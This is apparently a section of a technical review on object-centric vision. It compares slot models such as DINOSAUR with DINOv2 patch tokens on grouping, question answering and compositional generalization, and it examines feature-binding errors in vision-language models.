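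Compositional contrast measures how much pixels depend on more than one slot. For each pixel and each pair of slots, it multiplies how strongly a small change in each slot affects the pixel, then sums these products. If three pixels respond to two slots with strengths of (2, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 0.5), the products are 0, 0 and 0.5, so the contrast is 0.5. It is zero only if no pixel depends on more than one slot. Its size also depends on the arbitrary scale of the slot values, since doubling them all without changing the images halves every gradient and reduces the contrast to a quarter.

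A slot can contain information that the decoder doesn't use, so a contrast of zero doesn't by itself guarantee that each slot contains everything about one object and nothing about the others. Brady and colleagues proved that it does if several other conditions hold. In the real scenes, every pixel must depend on only one object, the parts of an object must share information, such as a common position or colour, and the image must determine all the objects' properties. The model must reconstruct the images perfectly, and its slots must have exactly as many dimensions in total as the objects have properties.

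The proof relies on the slots' limited capacity. Suppose two objects have three properties each and two slots have three dimensions each. Drawing the front of one object from one slot and its back from the other would take more than three dimensions, because both slots would have to store the information that the front and back share. That would leave fewer than three of the six dimensions for the other object, which needs three.

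The theorem doesn't require the objects to be statistically independent, so it can still hold when, for example, knives usually lie next to forks. But reflections, transparent objects and the edges of occluding objects break the rule of one object per pixel, and real slot models usually have spare dimensions. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) relaxes some of these conditions. In one of its theorems, properties of different objects may affect some of the same pixels, provided that neither set of affected pixels contains the other. This allows for partial occlusion and shadows, but the theorem requires further conditions on how sparsely the decoder's dimensions affect the image.

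Training images also never show every combination of objects. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) proves that separation can extend to new combinations if training covers every state of each individual object. The proof also requires a decoder that draws each slot separately and adds up the results, and an encoder that recovers the right slots from images the decoder makes out of new combinations. An extra training loss encourages the encoder to do this.

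None of these guarantees covers DINOSAUR as it stands. Its masks depend on all slots through the softmax, so the decoder's output isn't a simple sum of separately decoded slots. It also reconstructs patch tokens instead of pixels. In an image of two zebras, attention can make a DINO token on the left zebra change when the right one moves. A decoder that reproduces this change correctly has to break the rule that each output depends on only one object.

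### Using the scores on patch tokens

A plain vision transformer has no slots, but researchers can make a vector for each object by averaging the patch tokens within its true outline. For an object that covers the patches $P_k$,

$$\bar x_k = \frac{1}{|P_k|}\sum_{i \in P_k} x_i.$$

The outline also determines which vector belongs to which object, so no matching is necessary. DCI can then measure how separately $\bar x_k$ stores the object's properties, though only along the network's own axes. The slot identifiability score can also be computed by predicting each object's properties from its vector, then subtracting how well that vector predicts the other objects' properties. FG-ARI and mBO need only a clustering of the tokens, as in the k-means row of the MOVi-C table. Compositional contrast can't be computed directly because there is no decoder. One could train a decoder on the averaged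 tokens, but the result would depend on that decoder as well as on the transformer.

When a model's tokens are averaged within each object's true outline, the outlines account for part of the score. Averaging raw pixels the same way gives vectors that contain nothing about other objects, as long as the objects are independent and don't overlap. Raw pixels could therefore beat DINOv2 on the part of the score that measures leakage, even though no network has grouped them into objects. A high score for averaged tokens shows that each vector is informative about its own object and contains little about the others, but not that the network found the objects. Comparisons with averaged pixels and with an untrained network would show how much the training contributed.

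A low score is ambiguous for a different reason. Attention gives every token some context, so a token for the first zebra may include information about the second that helps the network interpret the first. If the two kinds of information occupy different directions in the token's vector, later layers can still use them separately, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the network confuses the two animals.

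In photographs, correlations between objects lower the score even if nothing has leaked. Suppose the sizes of two zebras have a correlation of 0.8 because they usually stand at a similar distance from the camera. A vector that contains only the left zebra's size then predicts the right zebra's size with an $R^2$ of $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Even if it predicts the left zebra's size perfectly, its score is at most $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$. Rendered scenes with independent objects avoid this problem. For photographs, one could blank out everything except one object and measure how well its vector predicts the others. Only the improvement in that prediction when the network sees the full image would count as leakage, though blanked images are unusual inputs for the network.

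One can also predict the properties of all objects without outlines, from one vector for the whole scene. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, did this for models without slots and paired the predictions with the objects either by the lowest error or by a fixed order of properties. Pairing by error makes guessing easier. If every scene has one red and one blue object, the constant answer "red, blue" is always right after matching. Dittadi and colleagues therefore compared their results with the best predictions that don't depend on the image.

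Averaging the tokens within a slot model's own masks is a compromise that requires no labels. DINOSAUR was evaluated this way because its slots clustered poorly by category. On COCO, clustering the slots gave an mIoU of 13.4 percent against the labelled categories, while clustering DINO tokens averaged within the slots' masks gave 24.0 percent. Dev and colleagues also found that averaged patch tokens worked better than slots for answering questions about images and predicting object properties.

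## Do slots separate objects better than ordinary patch tokens?

DINOSAUR computes its slots from the patch tokens of a frozen vision transformer. These slots can't contain any information about an image that the tokens lack, but they may be easier to use because each slot gathers the information about one object in one place. Whether slots do this better than the tokens depends on the task used to compare them.

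### Grouping patches

Dev and colleagues tested slot models on the same COCO photographs they had used to test the same-object probe with DINOv2's patch tokens. They counted a pair of patches as "same" if both went to the same slot. They tested a DINOSAUR model; FT-DINOSAUR, which also fine-tunes the encoder; and GLASS, which trains its slots with the help of an image generator. The table gives accuracy in percent.

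| Method | Large objects | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patch tokens with probe | 71.1 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR slots | 75.4 | 76.9 | 69.8 |
| DINOSAUR slots | 68.3 | 76.7 | 74.7 |
| GLASS slots | 69.0 | 67.2 | 62.1 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that slots add little to the grouping already present in the patch tokens. But the comparison is uneven, because the probe was trained on human outlines of objects and the slot models were not. One sentence in the paper describes the patch score as a threshold on the similarity of DINOv2 features, but the rest of the description and the table's caption indicate that it comes from the trained probe. The probe also gives a graded score, so researchers can set the cutoff where accuracy is highest, while a slot model produces a single division of the image. A model with the usual seven slots has to merge some objects in any photograph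 that contains more than seven.

The result therefore shows that patch tokens contain enough information for a probe trained with labels to match or beat slots on most objects, but not that the tokens would produce better groups without labels. On MOVi-C, plain clustering of DINO's tokens had a much lower FG-ARI than DINOSAUR's slots. A fairer test would train the same kind of probe on each patch's weights over the slots.

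### Answering questions

Dev and colleagues also connected slots and patch tokens to pretrained language models. They trained a small network to convert the visual vectors into inputs for the language model, then trained that network and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. These are the results with Vicuna-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters:

| Visual input | MME | POPE | CV-Bench | GQA | RefCOCO |
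|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patch tokens | 1,661 | 86.8 | 59.2 | 63.1 | 67.4 |
| GLASS slots | 1,654 | 82.4 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 39.7 |
| DINOSAURv2 slots | 1,510 | 82.6 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 35.5 |
| FT-DINOSAUR slots | 1,437 | 82.3 | 54.7 | 56.5 | 45.1 |
| DINO patch tokens | 1,478 | 81.3 | 54.4 | 57.9 | 53.3 |
| SPOT slots (from DINO) | 1,395 | 78.7 | 55.2 | 54.3 | 23.2 |

DINOSAURv2 is DINOSAUR with DINOv2 as its encoder. MME scores are total points for perception and reasoning, and the other columns are percentages. POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture, CV-Bench tests counting, spatial relations and depth, and GQA has questions that take several steps to answer. Slots do worst on RefCOCO, which tests whether a model can locate an object from a description. Even the older DINO's patch tokens beat every slot model on this benchmark.

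Patch tokens outperform slots in all but a few comparisons. On CV-Bench, however, SPOT's slots score slightly higher than DINO's patch tokens, and GLASS's slots beat DINOv2's patch tokens by 46.7 to 44.3 when the language model has only 0.5 billion parameters.

The gap may arise because the slot models provide seven vectors, while DINOv2 provides 576 tokens at this resolution. When Dev and colleagues raised FT-DINOSAUR to 144 slots, its MME score rose by only 16 points. However, FT-DINOSAUR was trained with seven slots, so the extra ones may have split objects into parts instead of adding detail.

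Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, used a similar set-up and described slots as competitive with patch tokens, but their figures suggest that this depends on the question. On POPE, DINOSAURv2 kept about 95 percent of DINOv2's margin over a control that received random noise instead of visual vectors, but on GQA it kept only 74 percent. Seven slots seem to be enough to tell whether an object is present, but often too few for questions about how it relates to other objects.

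### What a slot loses

To test whether the slot vectors themselves lose information, Dev and colleagues replaced each slot with the average of the frozen DINOv2 tokens inside its mask. This changes the vectors' contents but not their number or the regions they cover. The researchers used the averaged vectors to answer questions and predict each object's category and position.

| Masks from | Vector | Category (%) | Horizontal position ($R^2$) | MME | POPE | CV-Bench |
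|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAURv2 | Slot | 62.8 | 0.50 | 1,510 | 82.6 | 56.5 |
| DINOSAURv2 | Patch average | 62.8 | 0.50 | 1,537 | 82.4 | 56.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Slot | 49.1 | 0.44 | 1,436 | 82.3 | 55.5 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Patch average | 61.2 | 0.50 | 1,614 | 83.0 | 58.5 |

DINOSAURv2's slots lose almost nothing compared with the averaged patch tokens, while FT-DINOSAUR's lose a lot. Dev and colleagues attribute the loss to the slot encoding process in general, but the gap between the two models suggests a cause specific to FT-DINOSAUR. Its slots have 256 dimensions, whereas DINOSAURv2's have 768. Its slots also come from a fine-tuned encoder, while the averaged tokens come from the original DINOv2. Singh and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a dataset as small as COCO may have made the features less general. Averaging FT-DINOSAUR's fine-tuned tokens would show how much of the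 loss happens before the slots form.

FT-DINOSAUR's category accuracy rose from 49.1 to 68.9 percent with 144 slots. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, because Dev and colleagues pair slots with objects in whichever way gives the lowest error, and more slots give each object more candidates. They also report that single patch tokens predict properties better than slots, but they took those patches from inside the true outlines of the six largest objects, while the slot models had to find the objects themselves.

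A slot model's decoder can also turn its slots back into a full grid of patch tokens. Dev and colleagues trained the language model on these reconstructed tokens, which removes the difference in token count between slots and patches. DINOSAURv2's reconstructions scored 55.8 on CV-Bench, compared with 59.2 for the original tokens, so the decoder did not restore what the slots had dropped. SPOT's reconstructions were an exception on MME, where they scored 1,561, compared with 1,478 for DINO's own tokens.

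### Better masks with the same kind of vector

The two patch-average rows in the table above both use frozen DINOv2 tokens and differ only in their masks. FT-DINOSAUR's masks fit objects better, and using them raised MME by 78 points, POPE by 0.6 and CV-Bench by 2.4. Better separation therefore helped the language model answer questions with the same underlying features.

A mask that covers a zebra and an equal area of grass gives a vector that is half grass, so it makes sense that tighter masks help. But the experiment compares only two sets of masks, which may differ in other ways, such as how they divide the background. Category accuracy also fell slightly with the better masks, from 62.8 to 61.2 percent. Gradually degrading the true outlines would show more clearly how much separation matters.

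The mask scores that Dev and colleagues quote for DINOSAURv2 are identical to those of the original DINOSAUR on COCO, which suggests a mix-up. FT-DINOSAUR does score higher than DINOSAURv2, however. Singh and colleagues measured an mBO of 36.1 for FT-DINOSAUR and 28.4 for DINOSAURv2.

### Whether discovery scores predict usefulness

If better masks help, models with higher discovery scores should give better answers. Singh and colleagues found no such pattern in four slot models:

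| Model | mIoU of masks on COCO | Accuracy on VQAv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | 34.5 | 61.0 |
| mFRESA | 30.6 | 65.8 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 27.3 | 63.8 |
| StableLSD | 24.5 | 62.1 |

VQAv2 is a set of questions about photographs. StableLSD learns by reconstructing images with a pretrained image generator. mFRESA, Singh and colleagues' extension of StableLSD, also reconstructs DINOv2 features and local edge directions. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.2, and Singh and colleagues conclude that discovery scores only weakly predict usefulness.

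That correlation depends entirely on FT-DINOSAUR. The other three models rank the same way on both measures, so without FT-DINOSAUR the correlation is 1. FT-DINOSAUR's vectors also lose the most compared with patch averages. Its masks are good but its vectors are poor, which is how a discovery score can mislead even though separation helps. Its disadvantage also varies with the language model. The table uses Phi-2, which has about 3 billion parameters. With the larger Qwen2-7B, FT-DINOSAUR nearly equalled DINOSAURv2 on VQAv2.

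In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024) trained 684 question-answering models on 15 types of visual representation. Among slot models on CLEVRTex, a set of rendered scenes with varied textures, neither mask agreement nor reconstruction error predicted accuracy well. One of these models, STEVE, had poor masks and the worst reconstructions but the second-highest accuracy. Accuracy did correlate strongly with how well a representation predicted object properties. A property test is therefore a better quick check than a mask score, presumably because it uses the same vectors that the next system receives.

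### A joint score for masks and answers

A model can also answer correctly using the wrong slot, which neither accuracy nor a mask score would reveal. Singh and colleagues propose attribution-aware grounded accuracy (AwGA) to detect this:

$$\text{AwGA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\;\text{IoU}(P_i, G_i).$$

For question $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $G_i$ is the region covered by the objects needed to answer the question. If there are $K$ such objects, $P_i$ is the combined mask of the $K$ slots that most influence the answer, where influence is how strongly a small change in the slot would change the output. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores the overlap between $P_i$ and $G_i$.

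Suppose a question is about two zebras that cover 20 patches each. The model answers correctly, but its two most influential slots are the left zebra and a 30-patch area of grass. The slots' masks share 20 patches with the true region, and the masks and true region together cover 70, so the answer scores 20/70 ≈ 0.29 instead of 1.

On GQA questions with outlined objects, again with Phi-2, FT-DINOSAUR had the best masks but one of the lowest accuracies, at 61.1 percent. Its AwGA was 13.3 percent. mFRESA had slightly worse masks, an accuracy of 67.6 percent and the highest AwGA, at 13.9 percent. All eight slot models had an AwGA between 11 and 14 percent, so either most of the influence came from slots outside the relevant objects, or the method failed to identify the slots that mattered. A different way of measuring influence gave scores about a third lower but ranked the models similarly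 (correlation 0.77).

AwGA can't show whether slots separate objects better than patch tokens do, because the $K$ most influential patches would cover only a tiny part of $K$ objects. A version for patch tokens could instead select as many patches as the true region contains.

### When slots win

Slots do best when the model that uses them is small or has little training data. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to choose among fixed answers, using either DINOv2's patch tokens or DINOSAURv2's slots as input. Slots gave better results on two of three rendered datasets and on GQA when the transformers had two layers, but patch tokens almost caught up when they had five. The patch tokens evidently contained the information, but a larger model was needed to extract it.

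New combinations of familiar properties are a harder test, and researchers have long expected slots to help with it. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) rendered scenes in the style of three datasets and reserved a fifth of all possible objects, such as a small metal cube, for the test. The training images showed each property of these objects, but never in the reserved combinations. The researchers made the task harder by training on fewer of the remaining objects. The table gives accuracy in percent on questions about the reserved objects.

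| Dataset | Objects seen in training (%) | DINOv2, 2 layers | DINOSAURv2, 2 layers | DINOv2, 5 layers | DINOSAURv2, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 80 | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| CLEVRTex | 40 | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| CLEVRTex | 20 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR | 10 | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 |
| Super-CLEVR | 5 | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 60.8 |
| Super-CLEVR | 1 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 |
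| MOVi-C | 80 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| MOVi-C | 40 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 55.6 |
| MOVi-C | 20 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

With a two-layer model, slots outperform patch tokens in eight of nine cases, by as much as 12 points. With a five-layer model, patch tokens do better in most of the easier cases, and the two are nearly equal in the hardest ones. Kapl and colleagues describe slots as superior in harder settings, but with the five-layer model the advantage there is at most 0.4 points.

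Slots also needed fewer training images. On MOVi-C with the most varied objects, patch tokens overtook them only with five layers and the full 40,000 images. A transformer also uses much less compute to process seven slots than 256 tokens. On the easiest version of Super-CLEVR, DINOv2 needed 1.5 times the compute to match DINOSAURv2's best result, and it ended 3.5 points ahead after using three times as much. These figures exclude the compute used to train the slot model.

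Part of the slots' advantage may come from extra training, because Kapl and colleagues trained a new slot model on each dataset but left DINOv2 unchanged. Giving DINOv2 the same extra training without slots would separate the effect of training from the effect of slots. Having fewer vectors does not explain the advantage by itself. When they reduced DINOv2's tokens to seven cluster averages, accuracy fell below that of slots in every case, by more than 20 points in some.

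These conditions largely explain why Dev and colleagues found a clear advantage for patch tokens. They used large pretrained language models and hundreds of thousands of examples, so neither capacity nor data was scarce. Singh and colleagues also found that slots did worse than patch tokens on SugarCrepe, where a model must choose between a correct caption and one with, for example, swapped attributes. With Qwen2-7B, DINOv2's patch tokens scored 88.1 percent and DINOSAURv2's slots scored 78.2 percent. Giving each object its own vector evidently didn't make it easier to keep the objects' attributes apart.

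### Cutting objects out of the image

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that segmentation models have largely solved the problem of finding objects, which leaves little reason to look for them inside a network. On MOVi-E, which has 11 to 23 objects per scene, the segmentation model HQES scored 87.2 on FG-ARI and 63.8 on mBO without training on that dataset, while FT-DINOSAUR scored 71.1 and 29.9.

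The OCCAM method cuts out each object, puts it on a grey background and encodes it separately. Other objects can then influence that object's vector only through errors in the mask. This guarantees a separation that attention between patch tokens doesn't provide, but it also removes useful context and requires running the encoder once per object.

The remaining difficulty is choosing the right cut-out. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this with CLIP on photographs with misleading backgrounds, such as water birds on land. They chose cut-outs either by the classifier's confidence or by the highest probability for the correct label. The second method is impossible in practice but shows what a perfect choice might achieve.

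| Input to CLIP | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | ImageNet-9 (%) | ImageNet-D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 83.6 | 91.9 | 17.6 |
| Cut-out chosen by confidence | 86.8 | 88.6 | 60.4 |
| Cut-out chosen with the correct label | 96.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 |

The last row probably overstates the benefit, because a background fragment that happens to resemble the correct category also counts as a success. On ImageNet-9, the realistic rule did worse than using the whole image.

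HQES's success means there is little reason to use slots when a system only needs good object outlines. It doesn't show that networks can learn to separate objects without labels, because HQES was trained on 151,000 images with segmentation masks.

### Binding errors in vision-language models

Separate objects are only useful to a language model if it can match each one with its features. Campbell and colleagues documented failures to do this in models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. When the target was the only green shape among red ones, the models always found it. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, their accuracy was about 90 percent with five objects and fell sharply with more. Both tasks used the same number of objects, so that number can't explain the difference.

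Campbell and colleagues counted feature triplets to predict such errors. A triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a red square, a red circle and a blue circle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a blue square. Models made more errors when describing scenes with more triplets.

The models also counted worst when all objects had the same colour and shape. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to the same interference, but identical objects have no features to swap, so miscounting them is a failure of object separation rather than binding. In a separate test on analogies between pairs of objects, the models generally made fewer mistakes when each pair appeared in its own image. GPT-4V listed all the features correctly for 85 percent of problems shown as one image and 100 percent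 of those shown as three.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for the mechanism in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. They gave the model a picture and a caption describing all but one of the objects, and it had to describe the remaining one. The model seems to do this in three steps. In layers 5 to 15 of the language model, the representations of the caption's words come to include the positions of the objects those words describe. Around layers 18 to 21, attention heads compute the position of the remaining object. From layer 21, other heads use this position to find the object's patches and retrieve its colour and shape.

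To test the last step, they averaged the difference between the keys at two positions over many images, which mostly cancels the content and leaves the position:

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k_B - k_A], \qquad k_A' = k_A + D, \qquad k_B' = k_B - D.$$

Adding $D$ to the keys of object A and subtracting it from those of object B makes each object appear to be in the other's place. When asked for A's colour, the model then gave B's in 93 to 99 percent of cases. The model therefore uses position as an index to objects, much as the attention heads that Sabri and colleagues studied in vision transformers do.

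This index was weaker when objects shared features. With nine objects, accuracy was 99 percent when all colours and shapes differed and 89 percent when objects shared them. With sixteen objects, it fell from 79 to 59 percent. Assouel and colleagues then replaced the layer-18 vector at the caption's last word with an average from images that had distinct objects and the same target position. Accuracy with shared features rose to 94 percent for nine objects and 70 percent for sixteen, closing about half of each gap. Because the replacement supplies the target's position, it would also correct cases in which the index was clear but pointed to the wrong object.

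*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) adds evidence from the newer Qwen2.5-VL, which made errors in visual search because its attention went to objects that shared a feature with the target.

Dev and colleagues found that this index was less clear with slots than with patch tokens. In 197 photographs, they correlated the language model's internal vectors with the position of the object in question. The correlation peaked at about 0.25 with patch tokens and stayed below 0.13 with slots. This fits the slot models' poor results on RefCOCO.

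### Whether the encoder or the language model causes the errors

A language model may confuse two objects because the vision encoder has mixed their features, or because it reads from the wrong tokens itself. To distinguish these cases, Dev and colleagues used a detector to find the objects named in a question and blacked out the rest of the image. They then encoded both versions and combined tokens from the two. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-VL, in percent:

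| Tokens on relevant objects | All other tokens | POPE | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | Original image | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| Blacked-out image | Original image | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| Original image | Blacked-out image | 81.5 | 80.5 |
| Blacked-out image | Blacked-out image | 81.9 | 80.2 |

Removing the irrelevant tokens produced most of the gain, even though the relevant ones still came from the full scene. Replacing the relevant tokens with tokens from the blacked-out image barely helped, but it should have helped most if the encoder had contaminated them with information from other objects. Dev and colleagues conclude that the interference arises mainly in the language model, which fails to ignore irrelevant tokens.

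The POPE result is flawed because the detector can reveal the answer. If a question asks about a remote control that isn't there and the detector finds none, the whole image goes black. CV-Bench is less affected, but the detector still helps by picking out the objects to count, and the gains are only about one point. For LLaVA-1.5, an older model, the two mixed conditions differed by 0.2 points on CV-Bench.

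Tokens outside an object may also hold information about it. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested how a model represents the order of coloured squares. Swapping only the squares' tokens between two images didn't reliably change the model's answer, but swapping whole strips of the image, including background, did. Removing background tokens can therefore remove some of the encoder's information about the objects, so token splicing doesn't cleanly separate the encoder's errors from the language model's.

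Other work also finds that information can reach the language model without determining its answer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studied pictures that contradict expectations based on language alone. The models had encoded the visual evidence even when their answers did not reflect it, though the study covered conflicts with prior expectations, not binding errors.

The repair by Assouel and colleagues is better evidence on binding because it changed one vector inside the language model and left the visual tokens unchanged. Given the right position, the model could often retrieve the right colour and shape from the same tokens. The patch tokens therefore already contained the information the model needed for roughly half of the extra errors that occurred when objects shared features.
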